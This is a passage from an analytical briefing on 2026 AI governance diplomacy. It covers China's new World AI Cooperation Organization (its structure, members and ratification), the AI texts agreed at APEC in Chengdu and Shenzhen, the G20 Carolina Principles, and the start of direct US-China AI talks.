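WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization outside the UN system. It rests on a treaty that creates permanent organs, so its legal form is firmer than that of Pax Silica, whose members sign a nonbinding declaration. According to SESEC, WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and it can admit nonmember states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC mentions no similar role for companies, whereas company executives had lunch with the leaders in Évian and sit on the ITU's new commission. WAICO had not yet settled its leadership when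 SESEC wrote.

The official summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". The organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. SESEC adds that it respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and that any state can join. It also lists three priorities for the work:

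1. Capacity-building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
2. Matching supply with demand, so that a country wanting to use AI in farming, for example, can find a partner that has the technology. Joint work on open-source software also belongs here.
3. Support for the UN, by carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

These are all tasks for the organization. Neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions a law that members must pass, a kind of model they must test or a restriction they must lift. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian report on the text, comes closest to describing a requirement. It says WAICO will help countries coordinate their national AI strategies, but a government could accept that help without changing anything.

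These accounts also do not give a budget, a scale of contributions or the Council's voting rules. The organization's independence will depend on those details. If each member has one vote but China pays for most of the staff and projects, the Secretariat will have good reason to avoid displeasing China however the Council votes. If members pay according to their wealth, the organization will depend less on China, though poorer members may have trouble paying.

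### Xi's speech and the new action plan

WAIC began in 2018, and since 2024 China has paired it with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. It is as much a trade fair as a diplomatic event. In 2026, more than 1,100 companies exhibited over 3,000 products, including a smartphone with an AI agent that can operate it. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended, as did 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers.

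Xi gave the keynote, which the premier had given in 2025. Wang Tianchan, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said in Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* that Xi's attendance showed how well the event fits the country's broader priorities. Xi described AI as an engine of growth that is moving from the "digital world" into the "physical world", and he wanted more real-world uses of it across the economy. He called for a governance framework based on consensus and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets as a clear rebuke of American policy. Foreign users of Fable 5 had regained access to the model only 16 days earlier, so his audience would have understood the reference.

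On safety he was less specific. According to Caixin Global, he said China would balance development and security by improving its laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines, so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. His offers to other countries were more concrete:

- 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years
- centers for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries
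- an AI system called Mazu, which gives early warning of dangerous weather, for 30 countries

The training offer is for 1,000 places a year. If divided evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the UN's main group of developing countries, that would be seven or eight people from each. That could make a real difference to a small regulator with no AI specialists, but it won't be enough to build a national industry.

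China made all three offers in its own name. A developing country doesn't seem to need WAICO membership to send someone on a course or to receive the weather system. This helps countries that would rather not join, but it leaves WAICO with no obvious benefit of its own to offer them.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued the new action plan at the conference. Tanner and colleagues report that it covers cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and security governance, but they mention no budget or deadlines. A collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries accompanied the plan. Having the NDRC issue the plan is a small change from 2025. A plan from the agency that coordinates China's industrial policy is more likely to affect what ministries and state companies do abroad than one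 from a conference.

### China's case for WAICO

Chinese officials start from the point that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), makes this point and argues that governance is also fragmented and lags behind AI's rapid advance. In the newspaper's view, cooperation can't wait, and China has responded by acting fast.

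Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the economic case for WAICO to his Pakistani counterpart on the evening of the signing. *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*, an article by 吳 on a Hong Kong news site, reports that he said the organization should let every country, especially those in the Global South, benefit equally from AI, and should keep an "intelligence gap" from opening up worldwide. People at the FCAI dialogue heard the same pitch in the launch, with China presenting itself as a partner that would help countries build their own abilities, in contrast to an exclusive club.

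The third element is openness. The agreement attaches no conditions about political systems or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. This matters to governments that expect a Western-led group to lecture them on democracy, and it contrasts with the "democratic values" in the Seoul Declaration, which China didn't sign. Wang used slightly less inclusive language when he told the Pakistani minister that China had worked with "like-minded" countries to set WAICO up, a term that Western governments also use for their own groupings.

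Plenty of evidence supports the complaint about representation. The UN scientific panel's figures show that the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's computing power and a similar share of its notable AI models. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing and spoke at WAIC, as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", a point that applies to his Chinese hosts too.

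A new organization is harder to reconcile with the complaint about fragmentation, or with China's position in Geneva that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing says WAICO supports the UN. Guterres was friendly to this view and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, though this falls short of endorsing it as part of the UN's own work. There is also a practical argument for WAICO, since the UN Dialogue can discuss AI for only two days a year, while an organization with a permanent staff could run training courses and joint projects all year. The West has an older body of this kind, the Global Partnership on AI, which operates under the OECD's principles. SESEC describes WAICO as its counterpart for developing countries.

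Leaders from the region came to Shanghai for their own reasons. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI and offered to host its Central Asian office. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, talked about online fraud and human trafficking. Thailand isn't on SESEC's list of WAICO members, so a head of government could evidently attend and speak without his country joining.

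### Who joined, and the remark about Africa

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's list, which counts Russia as part of Asia, gives these totals:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30-31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks high, since it is about 40% by ordinary population figures. China accounts for more than two-fifths of the countries' combined population.

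In the summary of the FCAI dialogue, speakers note that not many high-level figures signed, and that those who did came mostly from "large emerging economies". They also say that WAICO had no Western members and "few African participants". They were right about the West, since no member of the G7 or the EU has signed and the three European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

The speakers were wrong about Africa, at least if they meant the membership. The ten African founders are Algeria, Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also counts ten. African countries make up 34% of the original signatories, compared with 28% of the UN's members. The dialogue took place a week after the signing, so the speakers could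 have known this. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed after the dialogue but before Brookings published its briefing.

The speakers may have meant only that African governments joined but sent less senior people. The phrase about Africa follows one about high-level signatories, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account names five senior foreigners who signed, none of them African: the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, a deputy chief of staff to the Russian president, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. This reading is plausible, but the ministry gives the five as examples, so an African minister may have signed without being mentioned. The reading also fits badly with "large emerging economies", since Laos has about eight million people.

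The speakers may instead have been thinking of the 44 of Africa's 54 UN members that had not signed by the time of the dialogue, including Nigeria and Egypt, two of the three most populous. But by that standard most regions were poorly represented. India, the largest emerging economy after China, is missing too. Readers of the published sentence would think that Africa had largely ignored WAICO, when Africa is the second-largest region in the organization.

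### Is WAICO mainly for show?

The speakers' larger point, that WAICO is mostly about optics and offers no clear commitments, was hard to dispute in July. WAICO had not settled its leadership, its members' duties were vague, and only China had made definite promises. The later signings don't suggest much effort either. 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report from Chinese state television, gives the rank of each signer, and only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Five other countries signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam signed through its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stands in for an absent ambassador.

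However, an ambassador's signature has the same legal force as a minister's, and governments don't usually send deputy prime ministers to an event they consider empty. Some of these governments may have signed only to please China, which wouldn't give them a reason to do any work afterwards. Critics of Pax Silica similarly complain that it is a large group with a vague program, so anyone who dismisses WAICO for that reason should probably dismiss Pax Silica too.

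An October opinion article in The Business Times argues that WAICO doesn't need authority over anyone to shape how the world uses AI. It acknowledges that the West is tempted to see the founding as theater, but argues that this view misses the purpose. If this is right, we can infer very little about WAICO's eventual influence from its lack of binding duties.

### Would it spread Chinese standards?

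SESEC raises this worry most directly, noting that most WAICO members have limited technical abilities, so it's an open question whether the organization's openness will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". SESEC compares the pattern with China's Belt and Road Initiative. The Atlantic Council contributor who saw two visions of AI in 2025 made a similar comparison, describing China's approach as centralized, sovereign and state-led.

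Standards have been part of the plan from the start. In 2025, Ma said the organization would begin with guidelines. The RCC is an association of communications authorities from mostly former Soviet countries. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source.

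This could favor China without anyone imposing anything. Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to read chest X-rays, and WAICO's matching platform matches it with a Chinese supplier. Chinese instructors train the ministry's engineers on that supplier's software. When the ministry later writes rules for buying medical AI, its engineers copy the data formats and tests they already know. A European company can still bid, but it has to adapt its product first. The next ministry to write such rules will probably look at its neighbor's.

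The American plan to export a "full stack" would work in the same way, and the US government openly wants it to. Common standards also help buyers, who can switch between suppliers that follow them. The main danger for a poorer country is having a single supplier that also writes the standard. The country could protect itself by asking WAICO to adopt existing international standards where they are good enough, or by keeping enough expertise of its own to reject bad ones.

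The spread of standards through WAICO is so far a forecast, and none of these accounts identifies a technical standard that it has adopted. The two main criticisms of WAICO, that it is an exercise in optics and that it will spread standards, are in some tension. They could both turn out to be right if WAICO has little to do in 2026 but acquires working groups and money later.

### What Beijing emphasizes and what Chinese companies talk about

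People at the FCAI dialogue distinguished between the Chinese state and Chinese AI companies. The companies talk about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in much the same terms as their American competitors. The government is following the approach it took to earlier information technologies. It wants domestic industries to build AI into their work, and it presents China abroad as an open partner.

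Xi's speech fits this description well. The passages Chinese media quoted are about empowering industries, sharing benefits and training people. WAICO has the same emphasis, since its plan to match suppliers with users is about deploying existing AI.

The distinction can be overstated. Gu Jiawei, who runs the Chinese startup Ling.ai, told Sixth Tone that the next breakthrough would come in the real world and that what mattered most at WAIC was "seeing intelligence move from demonstration into daily life". His remarks closely resembled Xi's. Companies that sell devices have reasons to talk about applications, while those that train frontier models need grander goals to attract investors and researchers. Governments and companies also speak to different audiences. A government that wants to reassure developing countries is unlikely to say it's racing to build a superintelligence, whether or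 not it hopes its companies will build one.

Commercial pressure is also leading the companies to depart from the state's message. China is offering the world open models, but participants noticed a shift toward what they called a hybrid approach with staged releases. A company might, for example, sell access to its best model first and publish the weights months later, or publish only a smaller version. Countries that rely on free Chinese models would get them later than paying customers, and China's claim to be the open partner would depend on decisions by companies that need revenue.

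The participants disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Some thought Beijing would act on it only when there is evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models were already changing its attitude. The summary doesn't specify the actions, but the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is probably one of them. The American government cut off a leading company's foreign customers because of what a model could do to computer networks, which gives Chinese officials a reason to consider the risk to their own networks.

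Both sides have some evidence. The Chinese law that borrows its risk categories from the international safety reports is driving work to track those risks, which is more than rhetoric. But in Shanghai, Xi discussed safety as something to balance with development, and WAICO's aims mention it only in the most general terms. Neither his remarks nor those aims specify a level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. On the public evidence, the more skeptical participants describe Chinese policy as of July more accurately. Their opponents may still be right about where it is heading, since officials would probably discuss such a change privately before Xi mentioned it in a speech.

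### Ratification, and whether the agreement is in force

By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC lists. On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, reproduced in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify it. In 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai, Guo presents this as a sign of sincerity about setting up WAICO and promises to help make it a functioning organization, which it evidently was not yet.

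Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. China receives such notices because it is the depositary, the government that keeps a treaty's official records.

Klerk.ru reports that the agreement itself takes effect on 26 November 2026. That date is doubtful because the same article gives it as the day the Russian decree took effect. A treaty normally enters into force once a set number of countries have ratified or accepted it, often after a waiting period. WAICO's agreement could already be in force if its threshold is as low as two, but the Russian decree isn't proof of that. As of the start of December, 38 countries have signed the agreement, China and Russia have approved it at home, and its entry into force is unconfirmed.

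A country that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it is supposed to avoid undermining the treaty's purpose, and has few other obligations. Even if WAICO's agreement is in force, it binds only the countries that have ratified it. Most of the 38 had probably not done so by the end of November, since the first ratification came only that month. Chinese officials call all 38 "founding members", which makes the organization sound more complete than it is.

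### The first meeting

Members held what Tehran Times calls WAICO's first summit in Beijing in November, before the formalities were complete. Iran's delegation included officials from its foreign ministry and its vice-presidency for science. The newspaper wrongly lists Iran among the countries that signed on 16 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms that Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July.

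Iran proposed that WAICO create a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea. Iran's delegation also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and said that technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" widen the gap between countries. Zambia's ambassador had said something similar at the UN Dialogue on behalf of a China-backed group of countries.

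Mohammad Reza Ghaebi of the Iranian foreign ministry went much further, saying that American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran had led to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in the city of Minab. He urged countries to counter the military use of AI. At least one member has therefore already used WAICO to raise a subject outside the UN Dialogue's civilian mandate.

One delegation's speeches don't set WAICO's policy, and Tehran Times reports no decisions from the meeting, but the speeches suggest a problem for China. It wants WAICO to look like a practical body that any country could join, while some members will want to use it against the United States. If they succeed, membership will be more awkward for governments on good terms with both powers, and the United States will have a better excuse for staying out.

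### Invitations to Brussels and Washington

In October China invited the European Commission to join. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, says the Commission told experts from EU member countries about the offer that week, but doesn't report an answer. The EU already belonged to Pax Silica, but the two organizations' published aims don't prevent a government from belonging to both, as Kazakhstan does.

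The EU might find full membership legally awkward. SESEC says that any state can join WAICO, and the EU isn't a state. The agreement may provide for such cases, but observer status would be an easier first step. European officials could then follow the work on standards without committing the EU to it, and would avoid full membership, which some would see as a public break with Washington.

The invitation to the United States was more public. Shortly before the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that China would welcome the United States as a member. He argued that the two countries can compete and still cooperate, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. This article doesn't mention an American response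 either.

China gives up little by inviting the United States, which is very unlikely to accept. An American administration that objected to the UN appointing a panel of scientists would hardly join an organization based in Shanghai, where it would share a Council with Iran and Russia. Still, because China has invited it, the United States can't fairly say that WAICO excludes it. If WAICO deepens the divide, for now it does so mainly through American and European reluctance to join an organization that China started, and through whatever its members decide without them.

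## APEC and the G20, where both governments are members

The United States is unlikely to join WAICO, and China can't join the G7, but both belong to APEC and the G20. Both forums work by consensus, so either government can block a text, and a joint statement shows that neither did. A failure to agree is also visible, as in 2018, when APEC's leaders ended their meeting without a communiqué, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026).

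In 2026 China chaired APEC and the United States chaired the G20, which allows an unusually good comparison of the two governments. A host chooses the themes and usually writes the first draft, so each government had to decide how much of the other's language it could accept. Accepting it carries less risk because neither forum can bind its members.

### The July meetings in Chengdu

APEC's digital meetings took place in Chengdu, in southwestern China, not in Shanghai, where the Brookings briefing places them. Tanner and colleagues list what the organizers expected three of the meetings to produce, but the actual results were a little weaker.

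| Meeting | Expected result | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and AI ministers, 23 July | Joint ministerial statement | Joint ministerial statement |
| High-level forum on AI, 24 July | Action initiative on AI development | Statement on promoting AI development |
| Roundtable on data, 25 July | Initiative on data for growth | Chair's statement |

A chair's statement often means that a host couldn't get every member to agree to a common text. That isn't certain here, because the APEC (2026) text on data is written in the name of the member economies. (APEC calls its 21 members "economies" because Taiwan and Hong Kong are among them.)

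According to APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026), Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing opened the ministerial meeting, and Li Lecheng, the minister who had spoken for China in Geneva, chaired it. Neither that account nor Global Times' *Participants stress need to ensure tech dividends benefit all Asia-Pacific economies* (2026) names an American representative, so it is unclear from these sources whether Washington sent someone more senior than it had sent to the UN two weeks earlier.

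The ministers' Chengdu Statement is mostly about adopting AI. In the version published by APEC (2026), ministers encourage one another to speed up the "responsible adoption" of AI, help small businesses use it and teach people the necessary skills. They acknowledge the risks of data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI, but express "deep concern" only about the scams. They don't discuss whether a developer might lose control of a model, or how to test one before release.

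Li told the meeting that China was ready to promote joint standards-setting and rulemaking, according to *China-APEC seek even tighter technology ties* (2026), from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. In their statement, the ministers only encourage members to voluntarily share good practices on technical standards. Li also said afterwards that everyone had agreed to balance development with security, a standard phrase in Chinese policy that doesn't appear in the statement.

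China did better on open source. VietnamPlus' *Hội nghị Bộ trưởng về Công nghệ số và AI APEC* (2026) reported that ministers encouraged members to support open-source models, the first time APEC had taken up open source at ministerial level. This is useful to Beijing, whose industry ministry says Chinese open-source models lead the world in downloads. But the encouragement covers only models with "strong security assurance", and a government that distrusts Chinese models could say they don't qualify.

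The next day's forum on AI produced the more surprising text. China's internet regulator hosted the forum, yet members commend "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" to AI in the statement APEC (2026) published, a phrase an American official could have written. The statement also encourages AI development that "prioritizes security", which is closer to what Chinese officials usually say. Its main practical commitment is to hold more policy discussions in one of APEC's working groups.

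### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump attended the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18-19 November. The year before, in Gyeongju, South Korea, he had left before the leaders met, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States still accepted the APEC AI Initiative, which leaders endorsed that year and which runs from 2026 to 2030 (APEC, 2025), so Trump's attendance in Shenzhen did not mark a change in American willingness to sign.

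The 2026 text, the Shenzhen Outlook, has 23 points and very little on AI. ABC Color had expected AI regulation to be one of China's main themes, but reported that the leaders only commended APEC's efforts, such as the existing initiative, to advance discussions. *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), from Shanghai's City News Service, describes the result as a four-year roadmap for several subjects, including AI governance. That overstates the result, because the only multiyear AI plan in these accounts is the one from 2025.

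China had proposed a more ambitious statement at the last meeting of senior officials, on 16 November, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. It would have covered the digital economy, AI and human well-being, as well as the risks of developing AI unsafely. The leaders adopted a separate statement on technology, but it is about jobs and prosperity. The risks that press reports mention are data breaches, scams and deliberate misuse, none of which concerns a model that is dangerous in itself.

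Some late arguments were over what to call the technology. In September Trump had suggested renaming AI "superintelligence", or SI, because "artificial" makes it sound as if it isn't real, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Taiwan's delegation said that the terms "AI" and "SI" were among the main points in dispute shortly before the leaders adopted the text, UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* reports. It added that these disagreements should not be reduced to a contest between Washington and Beijing.

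The published wording may show how the negotiators settled this. In July the ministers referred to the misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies". The English passage quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* instead has "digital and emerging technologies", which avoids both names. Chinese and Russian accounts of the commitment, in UDN and Vesti, still mention artificial intelligence. The difference could come from translation, but it would also give each leader an acceptable text.

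China also called the document an "Outlook" instead of the usual "Declaration". UDN reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the host made this decision. The softer title might reflect a hard negotiation. However, Chinese state media kept calling the text a declaration, and Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) stresses that the leaders adopted it by consensus.

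Trump's speech to the other leaders was blunter than anything in the text. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He also said the technology had some "bad elements" that governments must manage very carefully. Chinese officials described the week quite differently. Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials' meetings, spoke of an "important consensus" on AI in CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026).

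Chen spoke the day after the United States tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The two governments could agree on an AI text and restrict each other's technology in the same week because APEC's texts don't cover export controls.

### The Carolina Principles

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1-2 September. The United States began by pressing the other members to avoid new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The ministers issued a joint statement and a separate list of 24 recommendations, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

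The principles never mention AI. They are about emerging technologies in general and follow a technology from research, through testing and commercialization, to wide use. Three of them are especially relevant to AI regulation:

- Governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector, where appropriate.
- They should focus any new regulation on novel problems that existing law can't adequately address.
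- When they consider a rule, they should take into account what people lose if a technology arrives late or not at all.

Under this approach, a medical regulator would check an AI system that reads X-rays, and a banking supervisor would check one that approves loans. A government would write new law only for what no existing regulator covers, such as a general-purpose model's ability to attack computer networks. How much regulation this allows depends on how many such gaps a government sees.

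Several news reports made the principles sound stricter than they are. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, a Bloomberg story, says they call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) makes the same claim. The published text has no such clause, so a country could still create an AI regulator and argue that it was filling a gap.

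The ministers' joint statement, which the G20 (2026) issued on 2 September, does discuss AI by name. It covers public services, skills, copyright, technical standards and supply chains. Lutnick wanted AI companies to be free to train on copyrighted works under fair use, but the ministers mention both consent from rightsholders and exceptions to copyright, and leave the choice to each country's legal process. They also encourage all members to promote access to "secure and trustworthy" AI models.

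They propose no common tests or limits for frontier models, although some people in Chapel Hill wanted international action. InfoCom reports that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission warned of new threats, citing a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models, and asked for close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also raised the need for international standards and oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, telling reporters that governments should regulate actual harm, not "theoretical and hypothetical harm."

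The emphasis has moved toward the American position since 2023. The Iranian news agency Mehr compares the principles with the declaration that G20 leaders adopted in New Delhi that year, which stressed human rights, transparency, safety and human oversight but also favored innovation. In 2026 the ministers start by assuming that existing rules work. But they didn't repudiate the earlier approach, and they refer approvingly to the older G20 AI Principles in both their statement and a companion text on AI skills, the G20 (2026) AI Prosperity Objectives.

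### Did China endorse them, and why?

The G20 didn't publish a list of endorsers with the principles, but there is good evidence that China agreed to them. The ministers adopted the statement by consensus, and Prokerala's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that "all 20 countries agree". Bloomberg included China and Russia among the backers, and according to Mehr, Reuters also reported that Chinese officials supported the principles.

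Lutnick's "all 20" is less exact. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and the text was issued only in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, which may explain that wording. The United States had just boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, so Washington and Beijing had more in common on paper at the G20 in September 2026 than ten months earlier.

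Within days, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *"卡罗来纳原则"藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), a commentary by a Fudan University scholar arguing that the principles serve American self-interest. In this view, they complement exports of the American AI stack by adding rules that make foreign markets easier to enter. Meanwhile, the United States keeps its chip controls on China, so it spreads technology to partners while restricting competitors. The scholar warns developing countries that using AI is different from having their own AI capabilities, and that access that is cheap at first could lead to dependence later.

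The commentary doesn't mention that China had endorsed the principles. Its best point is the contrast with export controls, since Lutnick said at the same meeting that he saw no reason to ease them. Its account of the rules is weaker because it repeats the claim about avoiding new regulators.

Beijing hasn't explained its decision in any of these accounts, so its motives can only be inferred. It gave up very little, because the principles are nonbinding and the ministers want each government to make its own policy on new technologies and "preserve national sovereignty" in doing so. Chinese diplomats have used similar language for years. The principles also support voluntary capacity-building and "domestic technological capabilities", which fits what China offers developing countries. Mehr adds that both powers benefit from lower barriers to developing and selling AI.

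Timing probably mattered as well. Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington a few weeks later, and China would need American consent for its own text in Shenzhen. Blocking Lutnick's principles would have put the meeting and that consent at risk.

China did accept some uncomfortable language. The ministers seek to address market barriers, including "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis" and unnecessary data localization (rules that force companies to keep data inside a country). American officials have complained for years about both kinds of policy in China. But the ministers left each government to decide which of its requirements are unnecessary.

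### Agreement on substance and agreement on wording

One way to separate the two is to ask whether a passage would require either government to change anything it already does.

The sovereignty passage is the clearest case of wording that each side can read in its own way. An American official can read it as rejecting global regulation of the kind Trump denounced in Shenzhen, while a Chinese official can read it as protecting a country's right to control AI at home and refuse rules written in Washington. The EU can cite it in defense of the AI Act. The ministers were more open about their differences in the Chengdu Statement, which acknowledged members' "different approaches" to AI policy.

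Technology sharing is another example. In Chengdu the ministers encouraged members to share AI knowledge and technologies voluntarily, "on mutually acceptable terms". This gave developing countries a reference to sharing, but the United States, China and every company that owns a model kept the right to refuse. The G20's sentence on promoting access to AI models is similar. A Chinese official could quote it against Anthropic, which a social media account linked to Chinese state television criticized that week for keeping its most powerful models from China. An American official could answer that access depends on security.

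The two governments also agree on some matters of substance. Both want businesses and public services to adopt AI quickly and more people to have the skills to use it. Both think governments should work together on scams and deliberate misuse. They also accepted, at least as a starting point, that regulators should look to existing law first. A government that wanted to slow AI down would have had trouble signing either text.

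The United States and China have not agreed in APEC or the G20 on what to do about the most capable models, where a common position would be hardest to reach. The joint texts are therefore evidence that the two governments can still sign something together, but little evidence about whether their views on severe risks are moving apart.

G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles when they meet in December at Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida. As of 5 December, they had not met.

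## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

APEC and the G20 left the most capable models out of their texts, so the American and Chinese governments had to discuss them directly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in December. By autumn the two governments had set up the US-China AI Dialogue and agreed in principle to a channel for reporting AI incidents. During the same months, Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models and tightened its controls on chips.

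### From the Beijing summit to the first talks

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw those talks largely as a way to stabilize the relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks. The United States sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department and treated the meeting as a specialized discussion of risk.

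Trump and Xi revived the idea of direct talks during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13-15 May. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date, agenda or list of agencies.

Washington gave the dialogue less prominence than Beijing did. The title of the White House fact sheet of 17 May refers to "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement. The paper took this as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. The lack of a statement did not amount to a denial, since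 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the agreement that month. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026).

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing began after four months. In July the governments still hadn't settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One source in Quartz's account expected China to need a month of internal consultations just to choose the ministries. China reportedly wanted technical rather than political talks, which is almost the reverse of its approach in 2024.

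Chinese commentators said Trump wanted the talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the signing of the WAICO agreement, according to Asia Times (2026). Former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This is a good reason to talk to a government one doesn't trust, though it may also make that government less forthcoming.

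### The September agreement

The first session took place on Sunday, 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one. They talked for about eight hours, mostly about trade. China Daily's report on the session, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI despite its headline. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

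Bessent gave more detail, telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI security incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). A commentator on Hong Kong's Phoenix TV, in *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤"暖场"* (2026), said that the Americans had proposed both the talks and the incident mechanism, and had kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment off the agenda. He thought China was trying not to commit to details too early.

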